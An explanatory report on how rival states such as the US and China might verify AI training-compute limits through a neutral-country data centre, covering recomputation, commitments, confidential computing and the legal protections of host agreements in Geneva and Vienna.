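# Hosting AI verification computers in a neutral country, and their legal status

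## Why would rival states want AI claims checked in a third country?

Verification is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another is keeping to it. In nuclear arms control, states have used satellites, seismometers and inspectors to do this. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need its own methods, because most of the relevant activity happens inside data centres, where a machine training a forbidden system looks much like one doing something harmless. One proposal is a data centre that both sides inspect and watch, where computers test each side's statements about its AI work without revealing its secrets to the other. A neutral facility is a data centre of this kind in a third country, though none appears to exist yet.

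Demand for a neutral site depends on states wanting limits on AI at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the parties to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty could not agree on verification, so they left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

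Suppose two states have agreed to cap any single training run at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. State A declares that its newest model took 6 × 10²⁴, and State B doubts it. A calculated its figure with a common rule of thumb for language models, in which training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A says it trained 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which gives the declared total. If A in fact used 20 trillion tokens, the run took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and broke the limit. B cannot settle this by testing the finished model, because a model's answers are a poor guide to how long it was trained.

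Compute is a natural thing to limit, for technical reasons given in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board. Advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, and the sites that supply it are large enough to find. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy, and inspectors can count them and measure what they do. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. By contrast, the Board judged that current methods for reading a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything to another party.

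### What B would need to see

In the running example, A is the prover, the state or company making the claim, and B is the verifier, which wants assurance that the claim is true. The roles swap when B makes a claim of its own.

The check begins before any dispute, while A is training the model. A saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. It then runs each snapshot, along with the training code and the data in the order it was used, through a mathematical function that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. A sends this string to B, who learns nothing useful about the file from it. If A later alters even one digit of the file, the function gives a different string, and finding another file that produces the original string would take an impractical amount of computing.

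The next step is recomputation, which means running a declared piece of work again and comparing the results. B picks one of the intervals, and A cannot predict which. A computer loads the snapshot from the start of that interval, trains it on the committed data with the committed code, and compares the result with the next snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If A had added extra data, the weights would not match. B does not need to repeat the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. If half of the intervals contained hidden training, ten random checks would miss all of them only about once in a thousand times (½ to the tenth power). Random checks would be much less likely to catch a violation confined to a few intervals.

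Recomputation cannot detect work that A never declares. A commitment shows that A has not changed its files since making it, but not that the files record what A's chips did. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) addresses the second problem by having A's hardware produce the commitments in a way that B can trust. The idea comes from a longer study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, in which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a "mutually verified data center" for the checking itself. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

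To repeat a stretch of training, a computer must hold the weights, code and data in usable form. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model, so a state will not give them to a rival. Harack notes that states fear a rival will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. China called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A government that objects to a rival collecting its models' output will not give that rival the weights.

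B also has secrets to protect, at least where an agreement covers more than compute. Its test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. If A sees the test beforehand, it can also train the model to pass.

Confidential computing is part of the answer. This feature of recent AI chips seals data off while a program works on it. Both sides read the program first, each supplies its private input, and each learns only the result. Harack reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, has already demonstrated such an exchange with Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand a great power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it is secure against every state. If the two sides cannot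 trust the chip alone to keep their secrets, the building's location matters a good deal because it affects who can get at the chip.

### The location problem

If the machines are in state A, its rival B will fear tampering. A's engineers and security services would be close to the site, and A would supply its electricity. Someone might swap a component before installation, or alter the program to report a match regardless of the recomputation's result. B could station inspectors there, but A could refuse them visas.

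If the computers were on B's soil, A would fear theft, because it would be sending the weights of its best model to a building that B could enter by force. B's specialists might then have as long as they liked with the hardware, and A might never learn that they had copied the weights.

If the agreement ends, which may well happen when relations are at their worst, the host keeps the machines and any data still on them. A can encrypt its files with a key that it holds at home, but it would still lose the chips. The chips are themselves in dispute between the United States and China. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept American export controls on AI chips out of the September 2026 talks, though Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the issue (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A verification centre in China stocked with the best American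 hardware would conflict with those controls.

In a third country, neither rival controls the building where the claims are checked. The host has no declaration of its own being checked and, if the two sides choose well, no frontier model that it could improve with stolen weights. Both sides can post guards and inspectors on equal terms, and neither keeps the premises if the other withdraws. These protections are limited, because the host's police and courts could still interfere and larger states can pressure the host.

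Using a third country also goes further than the best-known proposals. Harack calls a data centre neutral when both sides oversee it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists "neutral data centers" that the parties would build and physically secure together. Neither specifies which country the data centre should be in. The Board adds that checking devices built into the chips are particularly attractive where it is hard to find a third party that everyone trusts, which raises the question of whether such methods could make a neutral host unnecessary.

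### What a host can promise

Rival states that used a neutral facility would have less to fear from each other, but they would depend on the host country. International law has well-established concepts for limiting that dependence.

The host state is the country where the facility is located. Its police, courts and tax office have authority over the site, except where the state agrees to limit that authority.

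A hosting agreement is a treaty that sets the legal status of the site's premises, equipment, data and staff in the host state. The host might conclude it directly with A and B, or with an international body that A and B create to run the site.

Inviolability means that the host's authorities must protect the premises and archives it covers, and must not enter or search them without consent. Police with a valid domestic search warrant would still need that consent to enter.

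Immunity from execution protects property from seizure or attachment to enforce a court order. A builder whom the facility hasn't paid might win a judgment against it and still have no right to take its chips as payment.

Legal personality is a body's capacity to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims in its own name. A body without it could not own the machines, so they would have to belong to A, B, the host or a company, and the argument over who keeps them would begin again.

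Such arrangements do not turn a building into foreign territory, though many people believe they do, as they believe of embassies. The ground under an embassy remains the host state's territory. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 forbids the host's agents to enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and protects the premises from search and attachment, but it also requires diplomats to respect local law. In *Radwan v Radwan* (1973), an English court held that a divorce pronounced by a husband inside the Egyptian consulate in London had taken place in England.

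A neutral facility is on the host's own territory, not foreign soil, so the host's law still applies there. The facility's protection consists of promises by the host, and depends on how willing and able the host is to keep them under pressure.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

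The US and China revived talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of setting up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). On 19 May, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

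In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi was by then in the United States on a state visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official list of the visit's results, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents, but nothing about verification.

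An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so A could use it to repeat that its run stayed under the limit, but B still couldn't check whether that was true. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the US-China channel or what would count as an incident, and no date for the November exchange. Bessent had said a week earlier that the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing those methods is the closest item on the public agenda to verification.

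Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but the Chinese account doesn't mention one, and the BigGo report alone is weak evidence. It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place.

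Besides mistrust, the talks are held back by a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals, according to the Asia Society analysis. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with the companies and cannot block a release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. An agreement like the one between A and B would need an office on each side that can judge what counts as a match and has the authority to make its government accept that judgment.

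Researchers have gone further than officials. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other authors. It examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete claims that someone could check. "This run stayed under 10²⁵ operations" would be an example. The paper sorts the means of checking into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries might carry out verification research that both would trust. It notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as engagement with the authorities and industry.

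The idea of a neutral facility comes from researchers and the UN's scientific advisers. No government appears to have proposed one, and the advisers' brief includes a notice that its recommendations are not the UN's position.

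## How would a neutral computing facility work?

The fullest published design, by Harack and colleagues, uses two buildings. State A trains its model in its own data centre. A neutral facility abroad then receives a copy of the relevant files, a program there tests whether A's declaration is true, and both sides learn the result. No known system does all of this, though Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close.

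### From training run to result

Inspectors from both states, A and B, first compare each building with its plans, check that the equipment and wiring match the agreed list, and set up monitoring of the doors and staff. They return when A wants to replace parts or B challenges something, and they also make random visits. Each building also needs a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without someone noticing.

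While A trains its model, hardware that B's experts have examined produces the cryptographic commitments. In one version, confidential computing lets the chips sign a statement of which program they ran and on which files. In another, network equipment logs what passes between groups of chips. A keeps the full log and B gets only the commitments. A newer design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), puts the equipment at the edge of the data centre, where it would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. (A hash is the short string that serves as the commitment.)

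When a check is due, A encrypts the files and sends them to the neutral facility. A sends the key separately and can lock it so that only one particular machine at the facility can use it. A's model has 100 billion weights, and the most common training method also stores two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, one snapshot takes up about 1.2 terabytes, so a courier could carry ten of them on a few hard drives.

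Inside the facility, a computer hashes A's files again and compares the new hashes with the commitments that B already holds. If they match, the computer runs a test program that both sides have inspected, using confidential computing to hide A's files from B and B's test questions from A. Both sides receive the result, and the facility then deletes A's data in a way both can confirm.

A might still worry that B's hidden questions would reveal A's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that A can insist on a program whose only output is "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers carry at most a thousand bits, whereas A's model weights alone take up 3.2 trillion.

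The design works only for rules that a computer can test on digital files. On its own, it also cannot verify the work of a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because those tools can move data in and out. Many AI systems now use such tools, so an agreement about how they behave in use would need additional checks. A limit on training compute avoids most of this difficulty.

### Who controls the building

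In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the facility unless A and B both agreed. Harack and colleagues would combine this joint control with a host that is not strongly aligned with either side. A third state or an international institution could run the facility.

Baker and colleagues divide the work differently in what they call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. B supplies, guards and runs the chips because it fears that someone will rig the result. A, which fears theft, supervises the operators and controls everything that leaves. A's guards would search people on the way out and watch what appears on the screens. A might also surround the room with a metal cage to block radio signals.

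This arrangement gives each side the job it cares about most. However, to reproduce A's results exactly, B may need the same type of chip that A used, possibly from a supplier B does not trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could convert its code to run on B's hardware as well, so that B can compare the two sets of results.

Both sides might also fear a physical attack on the building. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that each might reserve the right to wipe, or even destroy, every data-storage device there without the other's consent. During an attack, A could erase its weights before soldiers reached the machines. But A could also use this right to stop a check it was about to fail. B would still hold the commitments, so A could not submit less incriminating files later, but B would have no result from the check. The agreement would need to specify what B may conclude if A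 cannot explain a wipe.

A facility that only checks claims could operate without any outside connection, an arrangement known as an air gap. Couriers would bring in the encrypted files, and the facility would need some simple way of announcing the result. It would also have to contain the radio waves and sound that computers give off, and prevent staff from carrying information out. An air gap makes the building harder to monitor, because A and B want cameras and sensors that report to them continuously, and each report sends a signal out of the site. Harack and colleagues don't resolve this conflict, but they note that a wired facility could instead permit a few specified signals and control those closely.

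They think construction could plausibly begin at once, but concede that the main technical barriers are "security issues with no publicly-known robust solutions". They rely on a 2024 study from RAND, an American research institute, which found that few if any organisations can withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable attackers. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even while confidential computing is switched on. Letting both sides inspect the building makes it harder to secure, because two states with first-rate intelligence services would have people inside.

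The most serious weakness in the proposal is that nobody has shown that a neutral facility could keep out a great power, though a small site with no customers and only a few approved programs should be easier to defend than a commercial data centre. Harack and colleagues say that the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether such facilities prove feasible.

### When the program is not enough

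A test program finds only what its programmers thought to look for. If it reports something odd, or if B doubts a particular file, a human assessor could investigate further. Harack and colleagues imagine assessors working inside the neutral facility, where A would have to approve whatever they saw. For each judgement, the assessor would send out one bit of information indicating whether A complies, which could be done with a flag visible from well outside the fence.

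Assessors would remain a security risk after their work ended, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. A mild precaution would bar them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. An extreme one would have them live and work in isolation for years, in a place that A has checked. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most cases, but would keep it as an option for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement. They also doubt that a person could learn much from a file as large as a finished model beyond what the software already reports. Assessors would be more useful for reviewing short documents, such as a plan for how a model will be used.

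Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI auditors. Like a person, an AI auditor could adapt its tests as it went along, but the facility could erase its memory afterwards. A and B would have to agree on an auditor, which may be difficult if one of them built it.

### How many chips the checks need

The size of the facility depends mostly on how it checks declarations. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed re-running only selected segments of a training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart apply the same idea in a "mutually trusted data center", which would ideally reveal only whether the declaration was correct. They estimate that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and call the trusted computers it requires "a tall order".

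None of these works specifies how much of a run to repeat, so the following figures are assumptions. If a training run used 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit in the A and B example, repeating 1% of it would take 10²⁴ operations. A facility with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second in total and finish the check in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

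Doubling the number of chips in the facility would halve the time it needs to repeat a given amount of work. If its chips are as fast as those of the country it checks, the share of that country's work it can repeat equals its number of chips divided by the country's. Repeating 1% of the work done by a million chips would therefore keep 10,000 chips busy all year. A facility of that size would be a substantial data centre, though far smaller than the ones it checks.

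Whether 1% is enough depends on how A cheats. Random checks easily catch widespread cheating, but A could train honestly for a while, do all its hidden training between two neighbouring snapshots, and then continue honestly. If A's records divide the run into 1,000 intervals, 999 would reproduce perfectly, and ten random checks would have only a 1% chance of finding the false one.

Baker and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which a cheat joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. They propose applying tests that need little computation to every interval, as well as more demanding tests to a few. For example, a program can look for an abrupt jump in the weights between consecutive snapshots without repeating any training. The facility would then need all 1,000 snapshots, about 1.2 petabytes, instead of ten.

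A could also cheat by submitting a "training" program that copies prepared numbers from the data into the weights. Recomputation would give a perfect match, because the facility would be repeating the fraud. To prevent this, the facility could require that weights change only through a simple function of the gradients, the quantities that show which way to adjust each weight. Other safeguards include starting from random weights and putting the data in a random order, both in a way that B can verify, so that A cannot arrange a convenient sequence in advance. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination would rule out every forgery, and researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

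A may have left some work out of its declaration, so re-running the declared work has to be part of a wider account of what A's chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart propose adding up all the uses that B has confirmed and comparing the total with what the chips could have done in the time. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run, B can be reassured. Power meters could help estimate the total, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) acknowledges that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. B needs recomputation or a similar method for that.

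The sums are rarely exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Under a limit of 10²⁵, that unexplained gap is half the limit.

### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

Another method, refereed delegation, would need hardly any computing at the neutral site. Two parties do the same work, and if their results differ, they narrow the dispute to one small step, which a referee then computes. Computer scientists worked out the method for ordinary programs in 2013. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning, mainly for customers who rent computing power from companies they do not trust.

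Suppose two parties each carry out a training run of 1,048,576 steps and end with different weights. The referee asks each for its commitment at the halfway point. If the commitments match, the runs diverged later; if not, they diverged earlier. Either way, the referee can rule out half of the steps. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, twenty halvings leave a single step. The parties agree on the weights before that step and disagree on the weights after it.

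One training step of a large model still takes a great deal of computation, so the parties break it down into separate mathematical operations and find the first one on which they differ. This might be the multiplication of two matrices, or tables of numbers, each with 8,192 rows and columns. Each entry in the answer takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or about 1.1 trillion. One chip of the assumed speed would finish them in about three thousandths of a second.

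In Verde, the parties send the referee a batch of hashes in each round, which takes fewer rounds than halving. With 32 intervals per round, four rounds would be enough for 1,048,576 (32⁴) steps. The parties do not store every step, so they have to repeat parts of the training to produce the later batches. If each party keeps 20 snapshots per round, it repeats less than 6% of the run. With 100 snapshots, it repeats less than 1.1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

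The referee often doesn't need to compute anything. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about a number going into the operation, a short proof based on their earlier commitments shows who is right. The referee does the calculation only when both parties put in the same numbers but report different answers.

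The table applies the assumed 1,000 chips to A's declared run and to the larger one.

| Method | A's run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations | A run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 174 days | 7.9 years |
| Repeat 1% | 42 hours | 29 days |
| Referee one matrix product | under a second, on one chip | under a second, on one chip |

### Making two chips agree

This works only if two honest parties get the same answer down to the last bit, and ordinarily they may not. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In the 32-bit format that many AI programs use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, and the resulting small discrepancies spread through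 a training run.

Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. It still does many calculations at once where the order makes no difference. On one Nvidia A100 chip, training a language model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with standard software. On an older, smaller Nvidia chip, it took 374% longer.

Exact matching would help a neutral facility even if it never used a referee. When results can differ slightly, B has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and A may be able to hide something within that margin. Exact matching removes the margin and lets the facility compare two hashes instead of two enormous files.

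RepOps is not yet ready to do this for A's model. Arun and colleagues measured its speed only on Nvidia chips, so they give no evidence that an American chip and a Chinese one would produce matching results. They also used a single chip in each set-up and left training across many chips to future work. But one snapshot of A's model would fill the memory of fifteen 80-gigabyte chips before any calculation began.

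Confidential computing has had a similar limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on an earlier report, says that the versions on AI chips do not yet protect work spread across several chips, though Nvidia has said it will extend them. Until they protect a whole cluster, a facility repeating part of a frontier training run would depend more on its guards and walls.

### Why a rival cannot be the second party

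Verde guarantees the right result as long as at least one party is honest. Two rival states, A and B, seem well suited to this condition because they are unlikely to conspire. But each must first run the whole job, and B cannot do so without A's code and training data, which A will not hand over. Even if A did, B would have to use as much computing as A had.

The neutral facility could act as the second party, but it would have to repeat the entire run, which on 1,000 chips takes 174 days for A's declared model and nearly eight years for the larger one. A second company in A's own country could do it faster, but B would suspect the two of colluding. In Verde, the referee also has access to secret information (the model's design, starting weights and training data), so in a dispute between states it would have to be inside the protected building.

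Partial re-running is therefore the realistic way to check training, and it requires the facility to have hundreds or thousands of chips instead of one. Refereed delegation could still settle a narrower dispute. If the facility re-runs one interval and gets a different result from A's, A may blame a faulty chip at the facility. Since A and the facility have both done the same computation, a small machine that both sides trust could find the first operation where their results differ and compute it to determine which is correct.

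### Computers abroad as a pledge

Harack and colleagues also consider a much larger neutral data centre, where states would train and run their models as well as check them. Files would never have to leave the building for verification. B would find the data centre easier to trust than a site that A runs, and inspectors would probably have fewer sites to cover.

There is also a political argument for keeping some computers in a neutral country. A would be putting those computers at risk if the agreement ended, so B can take their placement there as a sign that A intends to stay in the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could increase their share of computing abroad gradually and at the same pace, so that neither is ever much more exposed than the other.

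If A owns a million chips, losing the 1,000 in a checking facility would reduce its computing power by only 0.1%, which would hardly discourage it from leaving the agreement. Losing 300,000 would do it serious harm. A site large enough to deter a state from leaving would therefore have to be hundreds of times larger than one that only repeats samples of training.

That would give the host more power. Harack and colleagues believe a site used only for verification would give its host little power, but a country holding 30% of A's chips would have something A badly wanted back. The pledge would also weaken over time unless A kept renewing it, because chips go out of date and A could build replacements at home before it left.

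## What protection do international bodies in Geneva and Vienna have?

A and B could protect a neutral facility by creating an international organisation to run it and sign the hosting agreement. Switzerland and Austria have hosted such organisations for decades, and their agreements with them show how much protection a host is willing to promise.

### What a headquarters agreement contains

A headquarters agreement is a hosting agreement between a country and an international organisation. Switzerland signed an early one with the United Nations in 1946, when the UN took over from the League of Nations in Geneva. Under this agreement, Switzerland recognises the UN's legal personality, and nobody can sue the UN in a Swiss court unless the UN expressly agrees.

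Under the UN's agreement with Switzerland, its premises are inviolable and its property there is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and other interference. This immunity covers legislative action as well as action by officials and judges, so a Swiss law to take over the UN's computers would breach the agreement. The UN's documents are inviolable whether it owns them or only holds them. It may import and export equipment for official use despite Swiss restrictions, send messages in code, and send sealed bags with the same immunity as diplomatic ones.

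Most staff have narrower immunity from legal process, covering only what they say and do in their official capacity. The Secretary-General must waive a staff member's immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. At a neutral facility, a waiver could let the host's police question an operator about a disputed check, so A and B would both want a say in whether to grant one.

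If the UN and Switzerland disagree about what the agreement means, three arbitrators decide. The UN must also provide a way to settle private claims, such as those from contractors. Under a similar clause, the unpaid builder in the earlier example could take the facility to arbitration, though he still couldn't seize its chips.

The agreement is easy to end. If the two sides cannot agree on a change, either can denounce the whole agreement, which then ends after three months. In that time, a facility with 1,000 chips could complete about three of the 29-day checks described earlier.

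Newer Swiss agreements share much of their wording. The 2015 agreement with GCERF, a Geneva fund that supports local work against violent extremism, begins by granting it legal personality, freedom of action and inviolable premises. It protects the premises whoever owns them, so a neutral facility with the same clause could rent its building without losing this protection.

### Which bodies qualify in Switzerland

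Since 2008, a general Swiss law has set out who can receive this treatment. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007), known as the Host State Act, lists thirteen kinds of eligible institution, including intergovernmental organisations, international courts and bodies set up under a treaty to help carry it out. International non-governmental organisations are not eligible.

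An eligible body must be non-profit, serve an internationally useful purpose and work in international relations, and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decides, but for any grant lasting a year or more it first consults the canton where the body would be based and the neighbouring cantons.

An organisation's protection depends on its category under the accompanying ordinance, which the United Nations (2008) printed in its legal yearbook. Intergovernmental organisations and treaty bodies receive the full set of privileges. "Quasi-governmental" organisations, whose members are mostly states or public bodies, can get inviolable archives, tax exemptions and free movement of money, but not inviolable premises or immunity from execution. A facility in that category could therefore lose its chips to the builder.

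The Act sets no minimum number of members, so two states could be enough. It also covers arbitration tribunals, which often serve just two parties. A and B would best fit the category of treaty bodies, which requires only that a treaty create the body and give it tasks in carrying out that treaty.

Two hostile states have shared an institution in a neutral country before. In 1981, after the Tehran hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague, although they had broken off diplomatic relations. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine judges, and the other three come from third countries. When a former employee sued the tribunal, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1985 that it was immune from the suit even without a treaty granting immunity. The tribunal decides legal claims and holds nothing as valuable as a frontier model, but it shows that a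 body with two rival members can work and be immune from its host's courts.

A and B would still need to persuade the Federal Council that checking their AI claims was useful to other countries and of special interest to Switzerland, and both would have to accept Switzerland as host. They should also ask for a treaty rather than rely on a government decision. The Act lets the Federal Council revoke privileges if it finds abuse, whereas disputes about the meaning of the headquarters agreements go to arbitrators.

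Deadlock is a more serious problem for a body with two members. Headquarters agreements usually let the head of the organisation decide whether the host's police may enter. If A and B could not agree on a new director, it might be unclear who could refuse entry or appoint the body's arbitrator. One solution is to choose a director from a third country, require the consent of both A and B for any waiver, and keep the old director in office until A and B agree on a successor.

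### CERN's two hosts and its members

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that an international organisation can run computing on the scale a neutral facility would need. In 2020 it became clear that CERN's original data centre, at Meyrin in Switzerland, could not by itself handle the data from the laboratory's main particle collider (CERN, 2024). A second centre opened across the border at Prévessin, in France, in February 2024, with six equipment rooms that can each cool two megawatts of hardware (CERN, 2024).

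CERN's data centre at Prévessin has a capacity of 4 megawatts, which CERN plans to raise to 12. If an AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, a facility with 1,000 chips would need 1.5 megawatts and fit within the current capacity. A facility with 10,000 chips would need 15 megawatts, 3 more than the planned capacity.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955) bars Swiss officials from entering CERN's premises without the express consent of its Director-General. It also makes CERN's property immune from search and seizure wherever it is. An exchange of letters (Swiss Federal Council, 1974) limits this ban on entry to enclosed premises and land and to underground installations. A neutral facility whose agreement has similar wording should put its power supply and cooling equipment inside the fence so that the ban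 covers them.

The 1955 agreement also preserves the Federal Council's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) in the interest of Swiss security. The Council can act first, but must then contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect the laboratory's interests. A government might fairly ask for the same exception for a building full of foreign military secrets, but the clause doesn't define a security interest, and A and B would need a definition.

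CERN's site lies in both Switzerland and France, and France has its own agreement with CERN. A treaty between the two countries, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), applies Swiss law on the Swiss side of the site and French law on the French side. Under its current annex, in urgent cases, police investigating an offence on their own side may cross the border inside the site to arrest a suspect or seize evidence. They must respect CERN's privileges, and they hand over the person or object to the other country's officers. A neutral facility split between two countries would be harder for one host to shut down completely, but it would be subject to two police forces and two security exceptions.

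Inviolable premises can still be open to inspection. France and Switzerland oversee radiation safety at CERN under a joint agreement with the laboratory. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland*, an announcement by the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), describes the arrangement. A neutral facility could accept fire and electrical inspections on similar terms, with A's and B's guards escorting the inspectors.

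After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states voted in its Council to suspend Russia's observer status. They later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia. When it expired on 30 November 2024, several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. The 1955 agreement obliges Switzerland to let in members' representatives whatever its relations with their countries, but it does not protect against decisions by CERN itself.

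Russia was never a full member, so its position was weaker than A's or B's would be. If A and B were the only members, neither could outvote the other. But if they brought in other states to share the costs or make the body look more international, a majority might exclude one of them, unless the founding treaty required both A and B to consent to any decision on membership or access.

### The test ban data centre in Vienna

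The closest working equivalent to a neutral facility is the International Data Centre in Vienna. It belongs to the organisation that monitors the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Austria offered to be the host two years before the treaty was ready. Its offer, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 4 August 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Austria* (1994), expressly included an International Data Centre.

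The data come from a worldwide network, planned to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. Computers in Vienna pick out unusual signals, group those that came from the same event, and use their arrival times at different stations to work out where and when it happened. The software produces a first list of events within hours, which human analysts correct and publish as a reviewed bulletin.

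All states that have signed the treaty can receive both the bulletins and the raw data, usually through their own national data centres. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the Vienna centre, to judge whether a state has tested a bomb.

A state that doubts a bulletin from the test ban centre in Vienna can run the raw data through its own software, so it does not have to trust the centre's computers. B could not repeat a check of A's model this way, because A's files would have to stay secret. States would therefore need to trust a neutral AI facility's hardware more than they trust the test ban centre's, and the facility's legal protection would matter more.

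The test ban treaty is not in force. *CTBTO*, an older Austrian summary, lists China and the United States among the states that still had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and neither appears to have done so since. The treaty's data centre already operates under a Preparatory Commission that the signatories created in 1996. A and B could set up a similar commission to open a facility and test their methods before their own agreement took effect.

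Austria's promises to the Commission date from March 1997, and the CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2025) gives the text. Several of them would suit a computing facility well:

- The Commission can buy computers from any source, use encryption and set up its own communication links without special permission. Austria must let its equipment in and out of the country without restrictions.
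- Austria must provide police protection at the boundary. If the power supply fails, it must treat the Commission's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies.
- Austrian officials need the Executive Secretary's consent to enter. They may presume it in a fire or a life-threatening emergency, but must leave immediately if asked.
- The Commission can make rules for its own premises that override Austrian law where its work requires it. If Austria objects, the Commission's rule applies until arbitrators decide.
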